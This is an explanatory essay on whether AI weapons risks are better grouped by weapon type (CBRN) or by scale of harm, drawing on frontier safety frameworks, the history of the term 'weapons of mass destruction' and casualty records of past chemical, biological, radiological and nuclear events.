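# Grouping AI weapons risks by weapon type or by scale of harm

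## The two groupings and what a risk category is for

Large AI models can answer technical questions in chemistry, biology and physics, and the people who build, test and regulate them worry that a model could help someone make a weapon. They usually group these risks by weapon type, under the standard label CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Developers either treat the four as one category of AI risk or single out some of them. The alternative is to group the risks by scale of harm, according to whether an event would kill a great many people at once, start a pandemic, or close part of a city while killing few.

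The two groupings overlap but classify some events differently. The difference matters most when a developer decides how capable a model may become before extra safeguards are required. The better grouping for that decision depends partly on what a risk category is for.

### Four weapon types and three bands of harm

A chemical weapon is a chemical that someone uses to kill or injure through its toxic properties. This is roughly the definition in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty that bans them. A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism or a toxin to harm people, animals or plants. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material, and the best-known kind, the dirty bomb, does so with an ordinary explosive. A nuclear weapon produces a nuclear explosion, and a single one can destroy a city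 and potentially kill millions, according to *Weapons of mass destruction*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The list predates AI, since all four types appear in a 1948 United Nations definition, which UNODA's *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) quotes.

Weapon type, which some writers call "modality", is defined by physical mechanism, and the lines between types are mostly sharp. Toxins are an exception, because they are poisonous chemicals that living organisms produce, and the OPCW counts them as both chemical and biological weapons. The label "CBRN" also implies a scale of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes CBRN risks as broad classes of threat that could harm a large number of people, which adds a claim about consequences to a list of mechanisms.

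Sorting by harm magnitude, or severity, gives three bands:

- Mass-casualty events kill or injure many people in one event.
- Pandemic-class events spread from person to person and cause deaths across countries, on the order of COVID-19 or worse.
- Mass-disruption events do large economic or social damage with comparatively few deaths.

There are no agreed numbers for these bands. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges that developers share no standard quantitative definition of severity. It also notes that British officials count an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage, while the US emergency agency FEMA refers to "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption without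 giving a figure. Chin's example of a catastrophic risk is several million deaths, and one developer sets its threshold at 100 deaths. The highest of these harm floors (the minimum harm before an event counts) is more than ten thousand times the lowest.

The bands also don't form a single scale. "Pandemic-class" implies contagion, so a nuclear explosion that killed a million people would count only as a mass-casualty event. Mass disruption is measured mainly by lost money and disruption to normal life rather than by deaths. Assigning a band before an event also requires a forecast of the harm, whereas assigning a weapon type usually doesn't, because a question about a virus is biological whether or not anything comes of it.

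Even so, the bands separate risks that the CBRN label groups together. The Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs* lists radiological dispersal devices, the class that includes dirty bombs, as one type of CBRN weapon. Yet most of them would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or cause severe illness, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, and the explosive itself would do more bodily harm than the radioactive material. The radiation might reach a few blocks or a few miles. The other harms are fear, contaminated property and a possibly expensive cleanup, which is why the NRC calls the dirty bomb a "weapon of mass disruption". By contrast, UNODA warns that a deliberately released contagious disease could spread rapidly around the world, so it could kill people who were never near the release. Both are CBRN events, but the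 dirty bomb belongs in the mass-disruption band and the disease release, if the disease spread far enough, belongs in the pandemic-class band.

### Uplift and frontier safety frameworks

AI adds to weapons risk through uplift, which is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to cause harm compared with the other tools available to them. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found therefore provides no uplift, even if the text looks alarming.

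*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting definitions of the term. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, apply it to any improvement in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human. Developers also disagree about the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some compare a model with the tools of a fixed past year, and others with whatever is available now. A moving baseline can miss what the Forum calls "risk creep," in which each new model adds only a little to the one before, so no single step looks alarming while the total keeps growing.

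The term "uplift" doesn't indicate how large the potential harm is. A person can gain uplift towards contaminating a street or towards starting an epidemic. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make a related point about percentages in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They want increases in risk expressed in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

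The rules about uplift are mostly in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. The frameworks usually work through conditional promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a typical example: if a model proves able to meaningfully assist novices in creating and deploying CBRN weapons, the developer will add stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

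### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The "if" in that promise is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which extra safeguards are required. It doesn't specify how many people might die. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Older industries use actual numbers. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

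Risk here combines likelihood and severity, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. For a set of possible events *i*, each with yearly probability *p* and death toll *N*,

expected deaths per year = Σ *pᵢ* × *Nᵢ*

Suppose a model raises the yearly probability of some attack by one in a thousand. That adds 0.005 expected deaths a year if the attack would kill five people, and 5,000 if it would kill five million. These figures are invented, but they show that a capability threshold can miss differences in scale, because a test of how much the model helps might give the same score in both cases. Regulators often prefer a curve to a single figure for expected deaths. They plot the number of deaths against the frequency they will tolerate, which lets them be stricter about large disasters than expected deaths alone would imply.

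Even if risk is what people care about, developers write their policies around capability because they can test it. A developer has access to the model and can set it tasks, compare people who use it with people who don't, and repeat the exercise on the next model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites one such comparison, in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The evidence from physical laboratory work is mixed.

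Converting 4.16 into expected deaths requires estimates that no test of the model supplies: how many people want to carry out an attack, how many would use the model, whether accuracy on a screen carries over to a laboratory, and how well public health services would respond. Koessler and colleagues list further obstacles. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the risk of rare, very large events is hard to estimate. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors. Finally, a company that must stay below a risk limit has a motive to produce low estimates, and uncertain methods leave it room to do so.

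AI developers have mostly not expressed their tolerance for risk as a product of severity and probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks and found none that did.

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator first set a risk threshold. It would then build a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company or regulator would mainly rely on for day-to-day decisions. The risk threshold informs the process but doesn't determine the result, at least until risk estimates improve.

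This proposal bears on the choice of grouping because every risk threshold must apply to a defined type of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest distinguishing types by harm (deaths, injuries, economic damage) and then, optionally, by modality, so that deaths from biological attacks might have a separate limit from deaths from chemical ones. They think the second split is unnecessary but can be useful, because some modalities have better data than others, different government departments hold the information, and capability thresholds tend to follow a domain such as biology anyway. Their scheme starts with harm and adds weapon type for convenience, while current practice more or less does the reverse.

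How strict a limit should be also depends on how broad its category is. The US space industry once had three separate limits for the main dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), each set at 30 in a million. When it merged them, the combined limit became 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. Splitting CBRN into four categories, or into bands of harm, would likewise call for a stricter limit on each part. Four separate limits, each as loose as the old joint one, would together allow up to four times the risk.

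### Four jobs for a category

A risk category in a safety framework does at least four different things.

1. It sets what is in scope. The Frontier Model Forum names four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: the model adds to existing danger, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen fast or be irreversible. None of these refers to a weapon type, but CBRN is the first domain on the Forum's list. Its members, in other words, justify the category by harm and name it by mechanism. A dirty bomb gets in under the name. Whether it would get in under the severity test depends on the cleanup bill, since the Forum counts economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars as well as harm to many people.

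2. It organizes testing. Evaluators have to write tasks, find experts to grade them and decide what an unaided person could do. All of that follows the lines of scientific disciplines, and work such as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) takes the CBRN label as its starting point. A virologist can write a hard question about viruses. It is much less clear who would write one about mass disruption.

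3. It triggers safeguards. Here the developer needs to know how bad things could get, since the response should be in proportion. Some wording already mixes the two groupings: *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind threshold that carries a CBRN label but applies only when uplift leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The label says which tests to run, while the phrase about scale is supposed to settle whether the result matters. "Severe" has no number attached.

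4. It structures reporting. Regulators in California and the European Union now draw on these frameworks, so outsiders must be able to compare one company's report with another's. Weapon types help, because "biological" means nearly the same thing everywhere. "Mass-casualty" does not, as long as each author sets a different floor. On the other hand, a report that a model has crossed a CBRN threshold leaves its reader unsure whether to prepare for a contaminated street or a pandemic.

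A grouping can do one of these jobs well and another badly, so evidence that it works for testing does not show that it works for setting triggers. A developer could use both groupings, testing by weapon type and setting triggers by scale of harm. It would then need a risk model to turn a score on biology tasks into a judgement about how many people could die, and that model would depend on the estimates that are hardest to make.

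## How "weapons of mass destruction" came to group unlike weapons

Diplomats and soldiers grouped these weapons long before AI developers did, usually as "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD). Security scholars have argued for decades over whether they belong together. The debate matters for AI thresholds because the phrase describes a scale of harm, while most definitions list weapon types.

### From bombed cities to a United Nations list

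The earliest known use of the phrase is in a December 1937 Christmas message by Cosmo Lang, the Archbishop of Canterbury. Lang wrote of the suffering in Spain and China, where aircraft were bombing cities, and dreaded a wider war fought with "all the new weapons of mass destruction". The bombs were mostly ordinary explosives and incendiaries, so the phrase referred to what weapons did to people rather than how they worked.

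The term entered diplomacy in November 1945, three months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Enemark's *Farewell to WMD* (2011), a security scholar's case for dropping the term, quotes a communiqué in which the American, British and Canadian leaders sought to eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, later claimed to have written those words and said they covered biological weapons too. The United Nations General Assembly repeated the wording in January 1946 and that December extended it to weapons adaptable to mass destruction "now or in the future".

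In 1948 the UN had one commission for atomic and similar weapons and another for conventional armaments. The second commission needed to set the limits of its own work, so it adopted a two-part definition of weapons of mass destruction. The first part lists atomic explosives, weapons made of radioactive material, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. The second part adds any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or to the others on the list.

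These two parts follow different principles. A listed weapon counts because of how it works. The only word about consequences is "lethal", which sets no number of deaths, so a single chemical shell qualifies. An unlisted weapon counts only if it is new and its effects are large enough. Conventional bombs are neither listed nor new, so the 1948 definition leaves out the weapons Lang probably had in mind, even though one night of firebombing had killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo three years earlier.

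The comparison in the second part is also looser than it looks. A new weapon can qualify by matching the atomic bomb or any other weapon on the list, so it only has to be as destructive as the least destructive of them. The list includes radiological weapons, whose radiation would usually kill nobody. Under a literal reading, a future weapon that killed nobody might therefore count as a weapon of mass destruction. The commission is very unlikely to have meant that, but it was only dividing work between two committees, and a rough list was good enough for that purpose.

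### Forty definitions of one phrase

For the next four decades, according to Enemark, "weapons of mass destruction" almost always meant nuclear weapons. That changed around the 1991 Gulf War, when American officials worried about Iraq's chemical weapons. The phrase or its acronym appeared 31 times in President Clinton's 1998 National Security Strategy. In 2003, the year of the Iraq invasion, "WMD" appeared in 1,069 *New York Times* stories.

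Wider use brought more meanings. Seth Carus, of the US National Defense University, surveyed them in 2006 and found more than 40 definitions. As Enemark reports, nearly all fell into five groups:

1. nuclear, biological and chemical weapons
2. those three plus radiological weapons, which makes CBRN
3. CBRN plus high explosives, or CBRNE
4. CBRNE plus other means of massive disruption, such as cyber attacks
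5. weapons that cause massive destruction or kill large numbers of people, whatever their type

Only the fifth group classifies weapons purely by harm. The first three list weapon types, and the longer lists include weapons whose usual effects are smaller. The fourth combines a list with an effect, as the 1948 definition did, but the effect is now disruption.

US criminal law extends the term furthest toward small weapons. The federal offence of using a weapon of mass destruction covers any "destructive device", including bombs and grenades, and sets no minimum level of harm. Prosecutors have used it against Timothy McVeigh, whose truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, Richard Reid, who tried to set off a bomb in his shoe, and people with pipe bombs. In 2013 they charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev under the same law for the Boston Marathon bombing, in which two homemade bombs killed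 three people.

The Central Intelligence Agency used a narrower definition in a 2004 report on Iraq. Its glossary, which Enemark quotes, required chemical and biological weapons to be "of a certain size to count as WMD" and excluded single artillery rounds because they could do only limited damage. One part of the US government therefore counted a bomb in a backpack as a weapon of mass destruction, while another excluded a chemical shell. Both usages make some sense, since a prosecutor wants a charge that fits many kinds of attack and a weapons inspector wants to know whether a find matters. The CIA's definition is closer to what an AI threshold needs because it starts with weapon type and then adds a size requirement, but it doesn't specify the size.

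### From ABC to CBRN

The US military's labels listed types of weapon and didn't mention mass destruction. *It is Time to Retire Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an opinion piece by a US Army veteran, describes old manuals at the Army Chemical School that used ABC (atomic, biological, chemical) or CBR (chemical, bacteriological, radiological). By the time the author joined, the Army used NBC (nuclear, biological, chemical). Early in the author's career, "WMD" appeared only in translations of Soviet military writing. The US military now uses CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear).

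The new acronym put radiological weapons, which ABC and NBC had left out, alongside nuclear ones. The older acronyms had critics too. A 2003 Common Dreams opinion piece favored "ABC" over "WMD" but criticized it for already lumping together weapons of very different destructive capacity.

The label CBRN in effect keeps the list of weapons from the 1948 definition but drops the words "mass destruction" and the clause about future weapons. This makes it much clearer, because anyone can check whether a weapon uses a toxic chemical. But AI developers who adopted the label also adopted a list with no test of how much harm a weapon can do and no rule for adding new weapons. The label still carries the sense that everything on the list is catastrophic, as in Chin's use of it.

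### The technical complaint

Critics of the WMD category often conflate three complaints: that it is technically wrong, that politicians can abuse it, and that it produces bad defences. These complaints need separate treatment because they don't all support the same alternative.

In *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* (1998), Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist and former director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, made the technical case against grouping these weapons together. He argued that chemical weapons were "many orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) less lethal than nuclear weapons for the same weight of munitions. Biological weapons might in theory rival nuclear ones by weight, but nobody had demonstrated this, and the outcome would depend heavily on conditions. Panofsky suggested calling chemical weapons "weapons of indiscriminate destruction" or "weapons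 of terror" instead.

The three types also differ in how well people can protect themselves. Panofsky points out that British defences shot down roughly one attacking aircraft in ten during the Second World War, so a German unit was down to about a third of its strength after ten sorties. London was badly damaged but survived. The same success rate would have been worthless against thermonuclear weapons, since one large warhead would have wiped out most of the city. Masks and protective clothing can work quite well against chemical and biological weapons.

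The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2013 that a single nuclear weapon can cause massive destruction but a single chemical weapon can't. An attacker would need many chemical weapons to do extensive damage, just as with conventional weapons.

Lethality per kilogram and per weapon describe a device, but a risk threshold applies to an event, which may involve many weapons. A state with thousands of chemical shells could kill a great many people. The per-weapon comparison is probably a fair guide for the case that most worries AI developers, a small group with few resources, because such a group would have few weapons of any kind.

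The technical complaint is weaker for biological weapons. Enemark calls mass destruction an inherent property of nuclear weapons and a "potential but unlikely" one of biological weapons, partly because the few known biological attacks killed few people. Enemark also distrusts the much larger death tolls estimated in a 1993 report by a US congressional office, which called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary". That objection to the estimates is reasonable, but a few small attacks are weak evidence about rare large ones, and none of the attacks Enemark cites started an epidemic that spread from person to person.

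Enemark also cites biological weapons scholar Malcolm Dando's view that some biological attacks could cause mass destruction and others would not. If Dando is right, separating biological from chemical weapons solves only part of the problem, because the biological category still includes both contaminating a salad bar and releasing a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

These critics rely heavily on differences in severity, but they mostly want narrower weapon types rather than categories based on harm. Cirincione (2005), in *The End of “WMD”*, explained that the Carnegie Endowment's book series on proliferation was dropping the phrase because it merged weapons that differ in lethality, in how hard they are to acquire and in how well people can defend against them. The new volume would assess each kind of weapon separately. Enemark likewise wants treaties to name nuclear, biological and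 chemical weapons individually.

### The political complaint

The main example is Iraq. Cirincione argues that before the 2003 invasion, officials' repeated use of "weapons of mass destruction" merged a possible danger, that Iraq still had shells filled with anthrax, with a highly unlikely one, that it had nuclear bombs. A listener could take the likelihood from the first and the severity from the second, which amounts to calculating expected deaths by multiplying the probability of one event by the death toll of another.

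Enemark reports that a 2004 Carnegie study similarly concluded that the conflation had "distorted the cost-benefit analysis of the war". Enemark thinks a more careful description of the threat would have made the invasion harder to justify and so less likely. Mueller goes further, arguing that confusion about WMD drove the initial support for the invasion. Both claims are hard to prove because the US government had other arguments for war and the public had other reasons to back it.

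Governments on the other side have used the same ambiguity. In February 1991 Iraq's ambassador to the UN promised not to use chemical weapons unless someone used weapons of mass destruction against Iraq, then added that heavy conventional bombing might count. In 2004 Syria's president, Bashar Assad, offered to give up chemical and biological weapons only if Israel gave up its nuclear ones. Enemark observes that this would be a bad deal for any nuclear-armed state, but the shared label makes it sound like an even trade.

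Kallenborn (2020), a consultant on drones and WMD terrorism, doubts that the label confused people. *In Defense of 'WMD'* cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll on the civil war in Syria, in which only 17% of respondents favoured US military intervention. Support rose to 63% if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on civilians, and to 70% if it lost control of its chemical stockpile. The question was specifically about chemical weapons, so respondents weren't mistaking them for nuclear ones. The poll shows that chemical weapons alarm people even without the WMD label, but the label may still have made a difference in 2003, and a decade of talk about WMD may have shaped the answers in 2012.

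The political complaint applies to sorting by harm at least as much as to sorting by type. "Mass destruction" describes severity, and officials could apply it loosely to Iraq because nobody had to say how much destruction they meant. A safety framework that replaced "CBRN" with "catastrophic" without setting a numerical threshold would be open to the same abuse.

### The complaint about defence

Grouping these weapons together encourages a single response, which Enemark argues usually fits only one of them. Many armies keep specialist units for WMD attacks, but these are really useful only after a chemical attack, when they can detect the substance, decontaminate the area and treat casualties. They might disarm a nuclear device, but they can't do much about a nuclear explosion. After a secret biological attack, there may be nothing to respond to until people fall ill days or weeks later,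 and then the first responders are doctors and nurses. When members of a cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon in 1984, investigators took more than a year to connect the outbreak with the group.

Grouping these weapons together causes a similar problem for prevention. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003, commits participating countries to intercepting shipments of WMD and related materials. This suits nuclear weapons, because the materials are rare and governments can track them. Interception is less useful against biological weapons, since most agents occur in nature and in many laboratories, and much of the important knowledge is in scientists' heads.

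Panofsky also thinks it is a mistake for a government to deter chemical or biological attacks by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat raises those weapons to the status of "poor man's nuclear weapons" and expands the role of nuclear weapons when the United States had promised to reduce it. Enemark adds that the threat isn't very credible, because a biological attacker may be impossible to identify in time and a nuclear strike could be grossly disproportionate. Panofsky's larger worry was that alarm over Iraq's chemical and biological programmes drew attention away from the nuclear danger.

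Unlike the technical complaint, this one favours grouping by weapon type. If a chemical release and a disease outbreak would each kill a thousand people, a severity grouping puts them together. But the chemical release requires decontamination crews within minutes, while the outbreak requires hospitals that notice an odd illness, so response planners need to know the mechanism. The number of deaths matters more when deciding whether an AI model needs stricter controls at all.

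### What the replies defend

Kallenborn concedes that "mass destruction" is vague and that CBRN is clearer. But he argues that CBRN makes the mismatch worse because a list based on physical properties puts acid attacks by individuals beside nuclear weapons that destroy cities, and includes radiological weapons, which are better thought of as causing mass disruption. CBRN also offers no principle for adding a new weapon. He sees nothing that clearly links the listed types except tradition and policymakers' aims.

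Kallenborn's test case is the armed drone swarm that chooses its own targets. Such a swarm isn't a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but he argues that it could still be a weapon of mass destruction, because it can be large enough to pass any threshold and can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers. He uses 1,000 armed drones as a working minimum, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary until someone models the damage.

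This reply is the most relevant to AI thresholds, though it defends the second half of the 1948 definition. A developer whose framework covers only a list of weapon types has no rule for a model that helps someone build an unlisted weapon of similar effect. A harm test would provide that rule. Kallenborn's second criterion, whether a weapon can discriminate, is less useful for setting a threshold, because a thousand deaths are the same amount of harm whether or not the weapon could have spared civilians.

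Harm alone, however, would be too broad a criterion. Mueller once argued that economic sanctions may have contributed to more deaths after the Cold War than all weapons of mass destruction in history. *The Concept of WMD, and its Use against Syria* (Gowans, 2015), a polemical blog post, quotes this claim with approval. Even if it is true, sanctions are not something a weapons evaluator would be asked to test for, so the criterion must also limit the kind of cause.

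A second reply is that these weapons share a moral feature. Armies may not deliberately target civilians, and the philosopher Tony Coady holds that weapons of mass destruction are geared to breaking that rule, whereas conventional bombing need not break it. On this view, playing down the destructiveness of chemical weapons could make their use more acceptable. Enemark answers that the revulsion against poisoning or infecting people is more about how they die than how many die, so it doesn't depend on the phrase "mass destruction".

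Enemark's answer seems right, and it shows why the norm is a poor guide to capability thresholds. A ban works well when it applies at any scale, because no government can then argue that an attack with a single chemical shell was too small to count. An AI developer can apply the same rule to its model's behaviour by having it refuse to help with any chemical weapon, however minor. But a capability threshold has to take scale into account, because the safeguards it triggers are burdensome.

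Defenders also point to the treaties. Kallenborn calls the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons among the most successful arms control efforts ever. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the main treaty on each type, while China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the treaty banning landmines. Two further treaties, on outer space (1967) and the seabed (1971), prohibit stationing "weapons of mass destruction" there but don't define the term. Carus concluded that it was probably too late to abandon the phrase, partly because negotiators had the 1948 definition in mind, which gave the phrase a precise meaning. Enemark instead thinks the definition is deliberately open-ended. Both are partly right, because the definition's list of weapons is fairly precise but its clause on future weapons is not.

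The main treaties, though, each cover one weapon type, and their terms differ. The chemical treaty has an inspectorate, the biological treaty has no verification system, and the nuclear treaty lets five states keep their weapons. Panofsky found it perverse that nuclear weapons, the most destructive of the three types, were the only ones that remained legal for anybody. The success of these treaties therefore supports separate legal categories for each type. It lends little support to the joint category, and none to the idea that everything in it deserves the same AI safeguards.

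Shared emergency response is the most practical defence of the grouping. Protective clothing and masks help against both chemical and biological agents, so an army or fire service can reasonably buy equipment and train for the two together, even if Enemark is right that the specialist units are of little use after a nuclear explosion or a secret release of disease. But responders use the same suits whether an incident injures ten people or ten thousand, so the overlap in equipment doesn't help an AI developer decide how large an incident should trigger a safeguard.

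## What past attacks and accidents show

An event's death toll depends heavily on who or what caused it, so it makes sense to separate past events by cause before comparing weapon types.

### Attacks by governments

The only nuclear attacks so far were the two US attacks on Japan in August 1945. In *Counting the Dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020), the historian Alex Wellerstein found that estimates of the combined deaths cluster around 110,000, from American surveys in the 1940s, and 210,000, from a Japanese-led reassessment in the 1970s. The lower estimate for Nagasaki alone is about 40,000.

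In March 1988 Iraqi forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with poison gas. *Genocide in Iraq*, an investigation by Middle East Watch, now part of Human Rights Watch, puts the deaths at up to 5,000 civilians. An editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, puts the number of seriously injured at about 10,000. Middle East Watch recorded forty gas attacks on Kurdish targets between April 1987 and August 1988. It also estimated that Iraqi forces summarily killed 50,000 to 100,000 people in the wider campaign, so even a government with chemical weapons killed most of its victims by other means.

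The toll is less certain for Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs hit by a nerve agent attack in August 2013. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* blamed the Syrian government and gave a preliminary count of 1,429 dead. It also reported that three hospitals received about 3,600 patients in under three hours. AP's *Wide range of death tolls in alleged Syria gassing* reported at the time that estimates of the deaths varied widely. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières counted 355 deaths among those 3,600 patients, which leaves out anyone who never reached the three hospitals. Ghouta passes British officials' threshold of 1,000 deaths for a catastrophe on the American count but not on the hospital count.

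### Attacks by small groups

On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. Sources give 12, 13 or 14 deaths, partly because some victims died much later. The World's *30 years since Japan's worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025) reports that 12 people died that day and two afterwards. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives 13, based on payments under a victims' relief law. Jiji Press's *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) gives the latest toll as 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured.

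The number of people injured in the Tokyo subway sarin attack depends on what counts as an injury. Tokyo police received 6,226 injury reports, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, a health study. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) lists 54 people as severely injured and 980 as moderately affected. A threshold of 1,000 casualties would include the attack easily if every report counted, but only just if minor injuries were left out. A threshold of 100 deaths would exclude it. The same problem affects Aum's attack on the city of Matsumoto a year earlier, which killed eight people. Trial records give 140 injured, while the health study gives about 660.

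No good figure exists for the economic cost of the Tokyo attack. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports 3 billion yen (about $20 million) in government benefits, but that money compensated victims of all Aum's crimes and doesn't measure economic losses.

The anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001 and sickened 17 others. The Justice Department concluded that one man, the government scientist Bruce Ivins, had acted alone. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide*, a decontamination study, cites an estimate that the cleanup cost about $320 million, or $64 million for each death. A National Academies report on the cleanup described enormous economic and social consequences, and cited a poll in which a third of Americans said they were taking precautions with their mail. This was a biological attack, but its effects were much like those the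 Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects from a dirty bomb, so if it fits any of the three bands, it fits mass disruption.

On September 11, 2001, a small group using hijacked aircraft killed 2,977 people, according to the National September 11 Memorial & Museum. The New York City Partnership, a business group, put the cost to the city at about $83 billion. The attacks therefore passed both British floors, for deaths and for money, without a CBRN weapon.

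### Accidents and a pandemic

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Ackerman and Jacome (2018) write in *WMD Terrorism* that the leak killed several thousand people and may have been sabotage, a theory that the plant's owner, Union Carbide, promoted. Most accounts treat the leak as an accident. In a 2006 affidavit, the Indian government reported that 558,125 people were injured, most of them slightly. Union Carbide paid $470 million in a 1989 settlement.

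The radiation accident at Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 began when people took apart an abandoned medical device. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Radiological Accident in Goiânia* (1988) reports that four people died. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found contamination on or in 249 of them, about one in 450, so much of the burden fell on people who had suffered no physical harm.

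COVID-19 is the natural comparison for a pandemic-class attack. Its origin is still disputed, but nobody has shown that anyone released the virus on purpose. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) for 2020 and 2021, and the economic cost was trillions of dollars.

A dash in the table means that there is no settled figure.

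| Cause | Event | Deaths | Injuries or illness | Cost | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attack, nuclear | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 110,000 to 210,000 | – | – | Wellerstein |
| State attack, chemical | Halabja, 1988 | Up to 5,000 | About 10,000 | – | Deaths: Middle East Watch; injuries: VOA |
| State attack, chemical | Ghouta, 2013 | 355 (three hospitals) to 1,429 | About 3,600 patients | – | Low count: Médecins Sans Frontières; high count and patients: The White House |
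| Small group, chemical | Tokyo subway, 1995 | 14 | More than 6,000 | 3 billion yen in benefits, all Aum crimes | Deaths and injuries: Jiji Press; benefits: ABC News |
| Lone attacker, biological | US anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | 17 | About $320 million for cleanup | Deaths and illness: Justice Department; cleanup: *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide* |
| Small group, conventional | September 11, 2001 | 2,977 | – | About $83 billion, New York City | Deaths: 9/11 Memorial & Museum; cost: New York City Partnership |
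| Accident, chemical | Bhopal, 1984 | Several thousand | 558,125 | $470 million settlement | Deaths: Ackerman and Jacome; injuries: Indian government; settlement: Union Carbide |
| Accident, radiological | Goiânia, 1987 | 4 | 249 contaminated | – | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Natural, biological | COVID-19, 2020–2021 | 14.9 million | – | – | World Health Organization |

### The POICN database

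Famous cases are a biased sample, since people remember the attacks that did the most damage. The main attempt at a fuller record is the Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database, built at START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the database, which then held 517 events from 1990 to 2017.

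START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* covers ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts to use an agent, plots and "proto-plots", so an event in it need not have hurt anyone. Ackerman and Jacome count 400 chemical, 107 biological, 55 radiological and 18 nuclear events. The sum of 580 is higher than the number of events because some plotters considered more than one type of weapon.

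START has since extended and renamed the database. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a version with 593 events up to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. About 84% of the 284 used a chemical agent and about 10% (28) used a biological one. Radiological attacks made up less than 2%, and the last was in 2009. The nuclear entries, 3% of all events, are attempts to acquire material.

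At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an active insurgency. Binder criticizes researchers for long having grouped insurgents with terrorists, although insurgents often have more money and a safer place to work. The label "small group" is therefore imprecise too. An AI model might add to a much larger effort if it helped an armed movement that holds territory than if it helped a person working alone.

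### Small tolls and wide variation

Most of the attacks did little physical damage. Binder reports that 65 of the 284 are known to have killed someone through CBRN effects, which is 23% (the report prints 31.3%, apparently by mistake). For another 28, there is too little public information to count the deaths. That leaves at least 191 attacks, about two-thirds of the total, with no known deaths from the agent. The 284 attacks killed 546 people over 35 years, less than a fifth of the number who died on September 11.

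*CBRN terrorism*, a 2023 encyclopedia article by Binder and Ackerman, likewise finds that most incidents caused few casualties and a handful caused many. Ackerman and Jacome argue that no non-state group has ever carried out an unequivocal attack with a weapon of mass destruction, and they don't count the Tokyo attack as one. Their definition requires catastrophic casualties, widespread social disruption or devastating economic loss, on a scale that only the largest conventional attacks match. They say that nuclear weapons meet this definition automatically, but that whether chemical, biological or radiological weapons meet it depends on the attack.

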